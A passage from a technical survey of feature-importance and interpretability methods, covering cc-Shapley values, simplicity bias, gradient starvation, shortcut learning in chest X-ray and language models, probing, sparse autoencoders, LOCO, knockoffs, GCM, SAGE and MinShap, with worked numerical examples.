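The expression that replaces x₁ is the best classifier's formula, up to scale, so a model trained on the new features needs nothing else and gives the other feature no weight. The prediction still depends on the suppressor x₂, because x₂ is now part of the feature that receives the entire score. The feature with zero weight now contains some of x₁ and is no longer independent of the target. An explanation that assigns these scores to the original measurements is therefore wrong about what the model needs, although it happens to be right about marginal relevance.

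Clark and colleagues point out that the result doesn't extend to larger problems. If the data contain more independent sources of signal and noise than features, whitening has to mix informative and uninformative sources, which can make the explanations worse. Whitening also removes only linear dependence, and the features in a nonlinear problem may depend on each other in other ways.

### Causal context Shapley values

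Martin and Haufe argue that no method based only on observed data can reliably eliminate collider bias, because the data do not generally reveal which variables are colliders. Their causal context Shapley values, or cc-Shapley values, use a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. They keep the usual average over orders, but the features that come before feature j enter by intervention:

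contribution of j after S = E[Y ∣ Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y ∣ do(S)].

Feature j itself is still observed. The contribution of breakfast after glucose is calculated as if a doctor had set everybody's glucose to 130 with an infusion. The reading then no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so there is no reason for breakfast and diabetes to be related among people with this reading. The contribution of breakfast is 0, compared with −0.177 in the ordinary calculation. Giving everybody a breakfast of 100 g leaves the relationship between diabetes and glucose intact, so the contribution of glucose does not change.

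For the patient with a reading of 130 after 100 g, the values are therefore 0 for breakfast and −0.061 for glucose. These do not add up to −0.150, the difference between the patient's risk and the average. Unlike ordinary Shapley values, cc-Shapley values do not in general divide a prediction among the features.

They also don't measure causal relevance, since they credit glucose even though lowering it would not cure diabetes. Martin and Haufe compare them with do-Shapley values, an earlier method that intervenes on feature j as well. That method gives both features zero because neither affects the disease. Causal Shapley values explain the model's output instead of the disease. The output depends on the breakfast somebody enters, so these values again make a large breakfast look protective.

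In another simulation, body mass index raises the risk of diabetes from 12% at an index of 25 to 27% at 35. Both a high index and diabetes raise blood glucose and average blood sugar. Martin and Haufe count the index as a suppressor even though it is informative, because they apply the term to any feature connected to the target by a path through a collider. Ordinary Shapley values make a high index look protective because the index partly explains a high glucose reading. The cc-Shapley value of the index is positive and equals the relationship between the index and diabetes when no other feature is considered.

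Another test used real measurements of eight signalling proteins, with a causal graph from earlier research and the amount of one protein, PKA, as the target. A second protein, PKC, has a slight positive association with PKA. PKC's ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley values stayed positive. Nobody knows the correct scores for these proteins, so the result shows only that cc-Shapley stayed closer than ordinary Shapley to an analysis of each feature alone.

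Unlike a one-feature analysis, cc-Shapley values can detect pure interactions. Each input of an exclusive-or affects the target directly, and intervening on the other input gives the same information as observing it. For the inputs 1 and 0, each feature gets ¼. Martin and Haufe prove that a feature gets zero if the graph contains no path that could make it dependent on the target. They present this as the statistical association property, but it is weaker, because the inputs of an exclusive-or are independent of the target and still get credit. The weaker condition seems better to me because it excludes the breakfast but not the inputs of an exclusive-or.

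The method takes a lot of computation. With 20 features, there are 524,288 possible sets of other features for each one, and Martin and Haufe's procedure fits two models for every set. The method is also unsuitable for raw images, because a pixel has no fixed meaning and so can't be placed in a causal graph.

A more basic limitation is that the method requires the analyst to know the graph and assumes that no unrecorded variable affects two of the recorded ones. Algorithms can recover the graph from data in special cases, such as linear relationships with noise that is not normally distributed, but otherwise it usually has to come from expert knowledge. If an analyst wrongly assumed that glucose and breakfast cause diabetes, the calculation would no longer treat glucose as a collider, and a large breakfast would again get a negative score.

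## Which predictive features training picks up

A model that relies on a suppressor may also make little use of a feature that predicts the target perfectly, as when the Lasso drops one of two copies of a feature. Even without a penalty on the weights, gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, can lead a model to rely on some predictive features much more than on others.

### The effect of scale

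Suppose the target y is a length in yards, and the records contain the same length in yards (x₁ = y) and in feet (x₂ = 3y). For simplicity, let y have mean 0 and variance 1. The model is f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights starting at zero. At each step, gradient descent changes every weight in proportion to how fast the loss would fall if that weight increased. With squared error, the changes are proportional to

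E[(y − f(x))x₁] for w₁ and E[(y − f(x))x₂] for w₂.

Since x₂ is always three times x₁, w₂ always changes three times as much as w₁. The error reaches zero when w₁ + 3w₂ = 1, so the final weights are 0.1 and 0.3:

f(x) = 0.1x₁ + 0.3x₂ = 0.1y + 0.9y.

The measurements in feet and yards carry exactly the same information about the target, but the one in feet supplies 90% of the output because its values and weight are both larger. Its permutation importance is 2 × 0.9² = 1.62, compared with 0.02 for the measurement in yards.

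The result also depends on the initial weights. If w₁ starts at 1 and w₂ at 0, the error is already zero, so training changes nothing and the model never relies on x₂.

Scale matters less when the features are noisy. Let x₁ = y + e₁ and x₂ = 3(y + e₂), where e₁ and e₂ are independent errors with variance 0.25. At the start of training, the contribution of x₂ still grows nine times as fast as that of x₁. But there is now a single best linear model, in which the two features contribute equally, and gradient descent eventually reaches it. For a linear model, scale therefore affects the final result only if several models fit equally well or if training stops early.

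### Simplicity bias

Neural networks can ignore predictive features even when all the features have similar scales. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* with artificial data in which some features had a simpler relationship to the target than others. The simplest feature was positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single threshold separated them. For the complex features, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them required four thresholds. Each feature alone was enough to determine the class.

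The networks relied only on the simple feature. Randomising it reduced their performance to chance, while randomising all the complex features together had no effect. This was true even with 249 complex features and one simple one. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the team removed the simple feature from the data.

Shah and colleagues found the same behaviour with images. They placed a handwritten digit above a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

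Simplicity bias can also reduce accuracy. In another experiment, the simple feature predicted the right class for only 95% of examples, while each complex feature, now with seven bands, predicted it for all of them. The networks still relied only on the simple feature and were right on 94.0% to 94.9% of new examples. They were right on 98.4% to 99.9% of the training examples, which suggests that they memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning the complex features.

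Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that this kind of evidence came from partly artificial data, where the features are easy to identify. They define simplicity bias more generally and show that networks with one hidden layer have it. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their findings apply more widely.

### Gradient starvation

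One explanation is that a feature learned quickly removes the training signal for the others. For a label y of −1 or 1, the log loss is log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))). An example's influence on every weight is proportional to

1 / (1 + exp(y·f(x))).

This factor is 0.5 when the output is zero. Once an easily learned feature has raised y·f(x) to 5, the factor is 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. The example then has little effect on the weight of a second feature, even if that feature predicts the example equally well. The network can still learn the second feature from examples that the first gets wrong, if there are enough of them.

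*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and described how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a formal definition. Let sᵢ be the strength of feature i in the training data, and let zⱼ* be the trained network's response to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

dzⱼ*/d(sᵢ²) < 0,

so that making feature i stronger leaves the network less responsive to feature j. The paper proves that this happens in an approximation of very wide networks, when two features have unequal strengths and their learning is coupled.

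Its main example is a network with 500 hidden units that separates two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly made a straight boundary possible, and the network then ignored the vertical coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and standard penalties did not restore the curved boundary. A penalty on large outputs did, because it stops y·f(x), the label times the output, from growing so large that examples lose their influence on training.

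Gradient starvation isn't always harmful. According to the paper, ignoring weaker features can prevent overfitting if the dominant feature remains reliable in new data.

### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate two properties that earlier work often mixed together. Predictivity is how reliably something in the input indicates the class, and availability is how easily a model can extract it. In an image, the individual features are pixels, but availability also applies to patterns across many pixels, such as a background or a texture.

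The team's artificial data contained two patterns spread over 100 features. The "core" pattern alone indicated the correct class 90% of the time. The other pattern was usually less predictive, but they made it more available by multiplying it by a larger number. They call this pattern the shortcut, whether or not it would fail in new settings. The two patterns were correlated, so even an optimal classifier might use both. They therefore measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the optimal classifier did.

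When the shortcut was available enough, networks relied on it too much, even though it was less predictive than the core pattern. With the shortcut amplified 64 times and 85% predictive, the optimal classifier gives the core pattern about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut. Networks deviated from this optimum, and deeper networks deviated more. Linear models showed relatively little bias, probably because the noise in the patterns gave them a single best solution that did not depend on scale.

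Hermann and colleagues also prove that linear networks are unbiased by their measure, which tests whether rescaling a feature changes the shape of the learned function. Under their approximation, a linear network can learn only one function, apart from a constant factor, so the measure is always zero. The proof therefore doesn't rule out an effect of scale on linear models. In the example of yards and feet, their formula for what a linear network learns gives the same lopsided model, 0.1x₁ + 0.3x₂. For networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, the theory predicts greater reliance on the more available of two equally predictive patterns. It gives the direction of this bias but not its size.

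The team found similar effects in images. A network that classified pictures of coloured circles and squares relied too much on the larger shape, even when its colour was less predictive. In photographs of birds, the bird indicated the correct label 99% of the time, and the team varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on photographs where bird and background conflicted fell much more than an optimal classifier's would. Removing the background's colour or parts of the background raised accuracy on these photographs.

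### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

An available pattern is especially harmful if it stops predicting the target once the model is in use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) argues that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of this problem.

In 2020, several research groups reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) noticed in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that many of the groups had got their images of patients with and without COVID-19 from different sources. Any systematic difference between the sources therefore predicted the disease.

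To test the effect, they built a similar data set by combining 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from a hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 408 X-rays from scientific publications and websites, most of them showing patients with COVID-19. In a second data set, the X-rays with and without COVID-19 all came from the region of Valencia in Spain. They trained networks on each data set and tested them on new images from the same sources (internal) and on images from the other data set (external). The table gives the AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random positive image above a random negative one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

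| Training data | Internal AUC | External AUC |
|---|---|---|
| US hospital and published images | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The networks in the first row lost about half of their advantage over chance. Taking all the images from one region did not prevent this, because the positive and negative images still came from different collections and periods. Simpler models also did much worse on the other data set. Networks did much worse too in a test that counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so a difference in labelling is an unlikely explanation.

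DeGrave and colleagues then examined what the networks relied on. Saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its influence on the output, sometimes highlighted the lungs. But they also highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the sources.

To check these maps, the team swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to almost 50% in the negative image, and fell only to about 99% in the positive one. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they usually appeared in positive images, also raised the estimate. Altering random patches of the same size almost always changed the estimate less. These results are evidence that the network relied on these patterns, but they come from individual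 images, so they don't show how often the patterns determined its predictions.

A test at another hospital can also miss a shortcut. In the Valencia data, 58.1% of positive images but only 4.7% of negative ones were taken with the X-ray beam passing from front to back. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise the direction of the beam at new hospitals too. A COVID-19 detector that relied on beam direction could do well at any hospital with the same difference. For this reason, they concluded that signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance.

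*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* reports that a network trained on images from two hospital systems had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same systems and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking patients only by how common pneumonia was in their hospital system gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data from the first two systems. A network could therefore do well on the internal test just by recognising the hospital system.

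Careful data collection can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in a widely used COVID-19 data set, but not in three that medical professionals had curated. One of the three was BIMCV, whose positive images DeGrave and colleagues had used in their Valencia data. Even when a collection lacks these shortcuts, an analyst can introduce one by combining it with images from elsewhere.

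### Shortcuts and irrelevant features

The marker on an X-ray predicts the diagnosis in the training data, so it will score high on a correct measure of marginal relevance. It is a shortcut because this association doesn't hold in ordinary hospital use.

A model can also rely on a feature that is irrelevant even in the population that supplied the training data, like the two nearly identical features in Ewald and colleagues' simulation. An analyst could discover this by checking whether the feature is associated with the target in more records from the same source. More images from the same sources would only confirm the association between the X-ray markers and the target. To recognise the markers as a shortcut, the analyst needs data from where the model will be used, or knowledge of how the images were made.

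This also limits what a better training method can do. In an account by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), Janizek says that existing techniques for reducing such associations do not work when the data source and the diagnosis are perfectly associated. The source then predicts the diagnosis perfectly, and nothing in the training data indicates that a model should not use it.

### Large language and video models

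*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), which models training as a competition between shortcut and core features, notes that larger models also learn shortcuts. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) gives a simple example with Coconut, a method that trains language models to reason in internal vectors instead of words. The researchers changed multiple-choice training questions so that C was the correct answer 75% of the time. Accuracy on validation questions fell only slightly, but the share of wrong answers that were C rose from about 30% to about 70%. Guessing C was a good strategy on the altered training questions, and overall accuracy gave little sign that the model had learned it.

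*Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about videos, with and without the video. Fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) taught a model regularities between the wording of questions and their answers. On the SSv2 benchmark, fine-tuning also increased how much the model gained from the video. On another benchmark, Perception Test, the model's accuracy without the video rose by 17.0 points, while its accuracy with the video stayed the same. The model had come to rely less on the video and more on the text, a change that its ordinary test score did not show.

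Shortcuts can also affect a model's reasoning. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), researchers trained models on arithmetic problems with written intermediate steps. In some problems, the value of one number correlated directly with the answer. The models were more likely to bypass the intermediate steps on these problems than on the full set.

Some fine-tuned models rely little on the shortcuts researchers test. *Belief-Sim* (2026) fine-tuned language models to simulate how susceptible different demographic groups are to misinformation. Removing or altering a suspected shortcut usually changed few predicted labels. The most sensitive model changed 11% of its predicted labels, but none when the researchers had trained only its final part. This test can detect reliance only on shortcuts the researchers thought to remove or alter.

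These experiments show that large models can learn shortcuts from their fine-tuning data. Unlike Hermann and colleagues' experiments, they don't vary predictivity and availability separately, so they are weaker evidence that shortcuts have the same causes in large models as in small networks.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

A model may also rely on a pattern that predicts the target but that people can't see. Suppose a small colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, each with an average of 0.05 in one class and −0.05 in the other, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single number indicates the right class only 52% of the time, but their sum does 99.7% of the time. Subtracting 0.1 from every number in an image of the first class would be hard to notice, yet it would make the sum indicate the wrong class.

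Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call such a pattern a useful, non-robust feature. They define a feature as any function g that computes a number from the input. With labels of −1 and 1, it is useful if

E[y·g(x)] > 0

and robustly useful if the average stays positive after an adversary has made the worst permitted small change to each input. A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second condition.

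To find out whether real images contain such features, they took photographs from a standard data set and chose a random new label for each. They then changed each photograph very slightly, so that an existing network assigned it the new label. A photograph of a dog might now be labelled "cat" but still look like a dog. They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled photographs and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

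The new network had good accuracy on unaltered photographs, even though the visible content of its training photographs had almost no connection with their labels. It must therefore have learned from the tiny changes, and the patterns it learned must also predict the correct class in unaltered photographs.

Non-robust features may continue to predict the target wherever people use the model, so they are not necessarily shortcuts. But a faithful explanation of a model that relies on them may look like noise. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that making explanations both faithful and meaningful to people requires changing how models are trained.

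Ilyas et al. acknowledge that small changes can also fool a network without exploiting useful features. A reply, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), accepts that non-robust features support good classification in the original experiment but re-examines how useful they are in other kinds of training.

### Information a network encodes but does not use

A network can also contain information that doesn't affect its output. Researchers often look for information with a probe, a simple model that they train to predict some property from the network's internal values, or activations. If a probe can predict whether a word is a noun or a verb, for example, the activations contain information about the word's part of speech.

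A probe's success in recovering a property from a network's activations is not evidence that the network uses the property. Suppose a network has two internal values, h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, and outputs h₁. A probe can recover x₂ perfectly, although x₂ has no effect on the output. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that language networks can encode linguistic properties that they don't need for their task. In the terms used for input features, a probe measures whether the activations are relevant to the property, while the researcher usually wants to know whether the output relies on it.

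Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, measure this reliance by removing the property and observing how the network's behaviour changes. They train a linear probe, delete the part of the activations that the probe uses, and repeat until a new probe can no longer predict the property. In BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, they found no correlation between how well a probe could recover a property and how important that property was for predicting words.

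Removal tests, like other importance measures, can mislead when features are correlated. Suppose h₁ and h₂ have a correlation of 0.9 and the output is still h₁. The first probe for h₂ would find h₂ itself, and the procedure would delete it. A second probe could still predict h₂ from h₁, so the procedure would delete h₁ too, and the output would become constant. This result would suggest that the network uses h₂, although the output depends only on h₁.

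Another approach changes the encoded property instead of deleting it. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) alters a language model's encoding of relative clauses and measures the effect on whether the model predicts a singular or plural verb. This gives more specific evidence about how the model uses the information, but the change can still affect correlated properties.

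A similar question arises with sparse autoencoders, which don't require the researcher to choose a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a few components at a time. Researchers or another language model then try to describe the text that activates each component, for example as "names of cities". Automated interpretability scores measure how well these descriptions predict when each component is active.

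In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues report that these scores did not separate trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from untrained ones with random weights. One possible reason is that even a random network preserves much of the structure of its input. A random linear layer with at least as many outputs as inputs usually loses no information, so a linear probe can recover from its output anything it could recover from the input. A component that responds to city names may therefore reflect the text rather than anything the network learned.

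An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. The new title is narrower and fits the evidence better. The scores are a poor test of what training has added, but sparse autoencoders may still find learned components in trained networks. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) continues this work by comparing sparse autoencoders with random baselines. Neither a clear description nor a high interpretability score establishes that a model uses a component. To test that, a researcher has to change the component's activity and measure the effect on the output.

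## Measuring importance in the data with the help of models

Changing part of a model and observing its output measures what the model relies on. Models can also help measure how relevant features are to the target. The accuracy of a well-trained model indicates how well its set of features can predict the target, and comparing models trained on different sets indicates what each feature adds.

One example will serve for all the methods. Let

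Y = X₁ + e,

where X₁, X₂ and the noise e are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise is independent of the features, and X₁ and X₂ have correlation ρ. The best model is f(x) = x₁, with a squared error of 1. X₂ predicts Y on its own but adds nothing once X₁ is known.

### Leave-one-covariate-out

The most direct method is leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO (a covariate is a feature). The analyst trains one model on all the features and another without feature j, then compares their average losses on new records. The difference estimates the feature's predictive relevance.

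Without X₁, the best guess of Y is ρX₂, which has a squared error of

E[(X₁ + e − ρX₂)²] = 1 + (1 − ρ²).

The LOCO importance of X₁ is therefore 1 − ρ², which is 0.19 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.02 at ρ = 0.99. The permutation importance of X₁ in the best model is 2 regardless of the correlation.

The 2 is the accuracy this particular model would lose if somebody replaced X₁ with unrelated values, which matters to a hospital worried about a faulty sensor. The 0.19 is the accuracy an analyst would lose by not collecting X₁ and instead training the best possible model on X₂. A hospital deciding whether to stop paying for a test needs this number.

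Raskutti and colleagues note that LOCO is zero exactly when a feature has no predictive relevance, if the analyst knows the lowest risks in the chosen model class with and without the feature. In practice, the two models trained with and without the feature both have to come close to those risks. Two copies of an essential feature also each score zero, because the model can still use one when the other is removed. Removing both together reveals their joint importance.

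Comparing two separately trained models also adds noise, partly because they have different numbers of features. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, describe a variant that shuffles the feature in the training data and trains a new model on all the columns. They applied it to random forests that predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled it without retraining, but low when they retrained, probably because other features such as the season contain much of the same information.

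Each feature requires training at least one more model, which takes a lot of computation for large networks. One shortcut keeps the original model and replaces the feature with its average. In the example, this gives X₁ an importance of 1 instead of 0.19, because the original model cannot shift weight from X₁ to X₂. Another shortcut, lazy training, uses the original network's gradients to approximate the result of retraining. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) develops this method for yes-or-no targets.

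### Importance without a particular algorithm

Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, define importance as

ψⱼ = V(f₀) − V(f₀,₋ⱼ),

where V measures predictive performance, f₀ is the best possible function of all the features, and f₀,₋ⱼ is the best one that ignores feature j. V can be the share of variance explained, the classification accuracy or the AUC, and j can be a group of features. In the example with ρ = 0.9, X₁ and X₂ together explain 50% of the variance of Y and X₂ alone explains 40.5%. The importance of X₁ is the difference, 0.095. This is LOCO's 0.19 divided by the variance of Y, which is 2.

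The main contribution of the paper is a confidence interval that allows flexible machine learning. The analyst divides the records into several parts. For each part, they train a full and a reduced model on the other parts and compare the models' performance on the part left out. They average the differences and compute

estimate ± 1.96 × τ/√n,

where n is the number of records and τ measures how much the contributions of individual records vary.

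Trained models are never exactly optimal, but small errors in them have little effect on the estimate. Since f₀ maximises V, a small departure from f₀ reduces V only by an amount proportional to the departure squared. The models' typical error must shrink faster than n^(−1/4), so that its square shrinks faster than sampling error, which shrinks at the rate n^(−1/2). Flexible models may not learn that fast when there are many features, and the interval can then miss the true importance too often.

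The interval also fails when the true importance is zero. The best full and reduced functions are then identical, so their sampling errors cancel and the usual formula for the interval no longer applies. Williamson and colleagues evaluate the full and reduced models on separate records, which makes the interval valid but much wider. With perfect models, 1,000 records and ρ = 0.9, the LOCO interval for X₁ would be about 0.19 ± 0.06 if both models were evaluated on all the records, and 0.19 ± 0.19 if each were evaluated on a separate half.

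In a very large sample, a feature's importance can be significantly above zero even when it is too small to matter in practice. Williamson and colleagues therefore also provide a test of whether importance exceeds a threshold the analyst chooses.

### Why shuffling forces a model to extrapolate

Shuffling a feature does not require training a new model, which explains much of the method's popularity. Hooker and Mentch argue that the method is misleading when features are correlated and the model is flexible. If a medical model uses sex and pregnancy, for example, shuffling the pregnancy column makes men as likely as women to be recorded as pregnant, so the importance score depends on predictions for patients who cannot exist.

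The example with ρ = 0.9 has the same problem. The difference between X₁ and X₂ has a variance of 0.2 in real records and 2 after shuffling. About a third of the shuffled records have a larger gap between the features than 99.7% of the real ones, and at ρ = 0.99 about three quarters do. Almost no training records have gaps this large, so the model's output for these shuffled records depends on how the algorithm extrapolates.

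Hooker and Mentch trained random forests on 200 records in which the target was x₁ plus a little noise, and x₂ was an irrelevant feature whose correlation with x₁ was about 0.9. A decision tree divides the inputs into boxes and predicts the average target of the training records in each box. A box that covers an empty corner, where x₁ is high and x₂ is low, must also include records from elsewhere. In some trees these records have a high x₁, and in others they have a low x₂ and therefore low targets. The forest averages the trees, so its output in the corner depends on both features, and shuffling x₂ increases the error. Neural networks extrapolated differently, and their outputs varied widely from one trained network to another.

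In another simulation, with 2,000 records and ten features, the target was a weighted sum plus noise. With forests and neural networks, two correlated features with weights of 1 ranked above three uncorrelated features with the same weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. Linear models ranked them correctly, because a linear formula that fits a linear target well also extrapolates well.

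The forest does depend on x₂ in the empty corners, so a high score for x₂ can accurately describe the forest, but it is not evidence that x₂ is relevant. Hooker and Mentch conclude that when analysts change a feature, they should either retrain the model or preserve the feature's correlations with the other features. The title of a later version, with Zhou as third author, states that variable importance requires at least one more model.

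*TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) introduces a test that detects when extrapolation has made permutation importance unreliable. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends avoiding unrestricted shuffling altogether. Its alternatives include a conditional version of permutation importance and a form of knockoffs, both of which keep the altered records realistic.

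### Conditional permutation

Conditional permutation replaces a feature with a new value drawn from its distribution given the other features. In the example, the new value is

X̃₁ = ρX₂ + √(1 − ρ²)·u,

where u is fresh standard normal noise. The model f(x) = x₁ then has a squared error of 1 + 2(1 − ρ²), so the importance of X₁ is 0.38 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.04 at ρ = 0.99. This is twice the LOCO importance. The model loses the part of X₁ that X₂ cannot predict, and it also treats the random substitute for that part as genuine. Hooker and Mentch show that this factor of two holds approximately for linear models in general.

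If a feature has no conditional relevance, the records with redrawn values have the same distribution as the originals, so any model has the same average loss on both. A nonzero score is therefore evidence of conditional relevance, even if the model fits badly. A score of zero is weaker evidence that the feature lacks conditional relevance, since a poor model may not use a relevant feature.

The difficult step is estimating the feature's distribution given the others. If an analyst assumed a correlation of 0.8 when the true one was 0.9, the calculated importance of X₁ would be 0.56 instead of 0.38. Ewald and colleagues describe a version that uses decision trees to estimate how the features depend on one another. If the estimate is too crude, the new records are unrealistic and the extrapolation problem returns.

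Relative feature importance generalises permutation importance by preserving a feature's relationship with only some of the other features. A doctor could use it to check whether a specific set of cheap tests could replace an expensive one. Preserving none of the relationships gives ordinary permutation importance, and preserving all of them gives the conditional version.

### Model-X knockoffs

Model-X knockoffs produce a list of features instead of a score. They are designed to select features with conditional relevance while limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of irrelevant features on the list.

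The analyst first generates an artificial partner, or knockoff, for every feature, without using the target. The knockoffs must be so similar to the originals that swapping any features with their partners leaves the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. The analyst then trains a model on the originals and knockoffs together and computes

Wⱼ = importance of feature j − importance of its knockoff.

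If a feature has no conditional relevance, the model has no reason to prefer it to its knockoff, so Wⱼ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative values therefore indicates how many of the large positive values are due to chance. The usual rule selects all features with Wⱼ ≥ t, where t is the smallest positive threshold at which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q,

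and q is the highest acceptable false discovery rate.

The guarantee holds at any sample size and for any model, but the analyst must know the distribution of the features well enough to construct valid knockoffs. Correlations also make the method less sensitive. If the analyst treats the two features in the example alike, each must have a correlation of at least 2ρ − 1 with its own knockoff. That is 0.8 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.98 at ρ = 0.99, which leaves the model little to distinguish the original from its knockoff. The rule is also unsuitable for very short lists, because with q = 10% it can't select fewer than ten features. It would therefore never select X₁ in the example.

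### The generalised covariance measure

The generalised covariance measure (GCM) tests whether a feature and the target are still related after the other features have explained what they can. One model predicts feature j from the other features, and another predicts the target from the same features. The measure is the average product of the two prediction errors:

E[(Xⱼ − E[Xⱼ ∣ X₋ⱼ])(Y − E[Y ∣ X₋ⱼ])].

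For X₁ in the example, the errors are X₁ − ρX₂ and X₁ − ρX₂ + e, and their average product is 1 − ρ². This equals the LOCO importance only because X₁ has a weight of 1 in the formula for Y. With a weight of 3, the GCM would triple and the LOCO importance would be nine times as large.

The analyst tests for conditional relevance by dividing the estimate by its standard error. With perfect predictions, the test would need about 60 records at ρ = 0.9 and 410 at ρ = 0.99 to detect X₁ 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level. The test is valid only if both models estimate the averages accurately.

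A feature can be relevant even when the covariance between the errors is zero. Suppose that Y = X₁², where X₁ is standard normal and independent of the other features. The errors from the best predictions of X₁ and Y using the other features are then X₁ and X₁² − 1, which have zero covariance even though X₁ determines Y.

### SAGE and MinShap

SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) is a Shapley value whose value function is the reduction in loss that a set of features makes possible. Like the other Shapley values based on risk, it gives credit to redundant features. In the example, the share of X₂ is 0.405 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.49 at ρ = 0.99.

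Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, illustrate the problem with a chain:

X₂ = X₁ + noise, X₃ = X₂ + noise, Y = X₃ + noise,

where X₁ and each noise term have variance 1. Only X₃ is useful once all three features are available. But X₁ reduces the error by 1 when it comes first, and X₂ reduces it by up to 2 when it comes before X₃. Averaging over the six orders gives Shapley values of 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6.

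MinShap takes a feature's minimum contribution across orders instead of the average. X₁ and X₂ contribute nothing when they come after X₃, so their scores are 0. X₃ contributes at least 1 in every order, so its score is 1. Zheng and Raskutti prove that if the data satisfy null monotonicity, a feature's MinShap score is zero exactly when the feature adds nothing to all the others combined. Null monotonicity means that a feature that adds nothing to some set of features also adds nothing to any larger set.

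The exclusive-or violates this condition, because each input is useless without the other but essential with it. Suppressors can violate it too. Zheng and Raskutti derive the condition from two assumptions, that the data contain no accidental independence and that the target does not cause any feature. But they overlook features with two causes in their proof. Let H be an unrecorded cause with Y = H and X₁ = H + X₂, where H and X₂ are independent with variance 1. X₂ is useless alone, so its MinShap score is 0. But X₁ and X₂ together determine Y exactly, so adding X₂ to X₁ reduces the unexplained share of Y's variance from 0.5 to 0. LOCO would correctly give X₂ a score of 0.5. If the data included H, X₂ would add nothing to the other features, and MinShap's score of 0 would be correct.

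When null monotonicity holds, MinShap and LOCO are zero for the same features, so MinShap's advantage must come from its behavior in finite samples. MinShap selects an irrelevant feature only if the feature appears useful in every sampled order. In simulations with 3,000 records and 20 features, Zheng and Raskutti found that LOCO often selected irrelevant features, the GCM often missed relevant ones, and MinShap was more accurate than either. In one simulation, the features MinShap selected in different runs had an average overlap of 0.98, compared with 0.71 for LOCO and 0.84 for the GCM. Repeating LOCO on many subsamples and keeping the features it selected most often made it about as stable as MinShap, but took longer.

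MinShap's strictness also makes it miss relevant features. LOCO and the GCM did better when there were few records or many relevant features. On Californian house prices, MinShap with random forests selected only latitude, longitude and median income. A forest trained on these three features had a squared error of 0.346, compared with 0.316 for one trained on the seven features the GCM selected, so MinShap had left out useful information.

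The table compares the methods that give scores. The last column gives the score of X₂ at ρ = 0.9.

| Method | X₁, ρ = 0.9 | X₁, ρ = 0.99 | X₂, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance in f(x) = x₁ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| LOCO | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Conditional permutation in f(x) = x₁ | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0 |
| GCM | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0 |
| SAGE | 0.595 | 0.51 | 0.405 |
| MinShap | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0 |

### Ten simulated mechanisms

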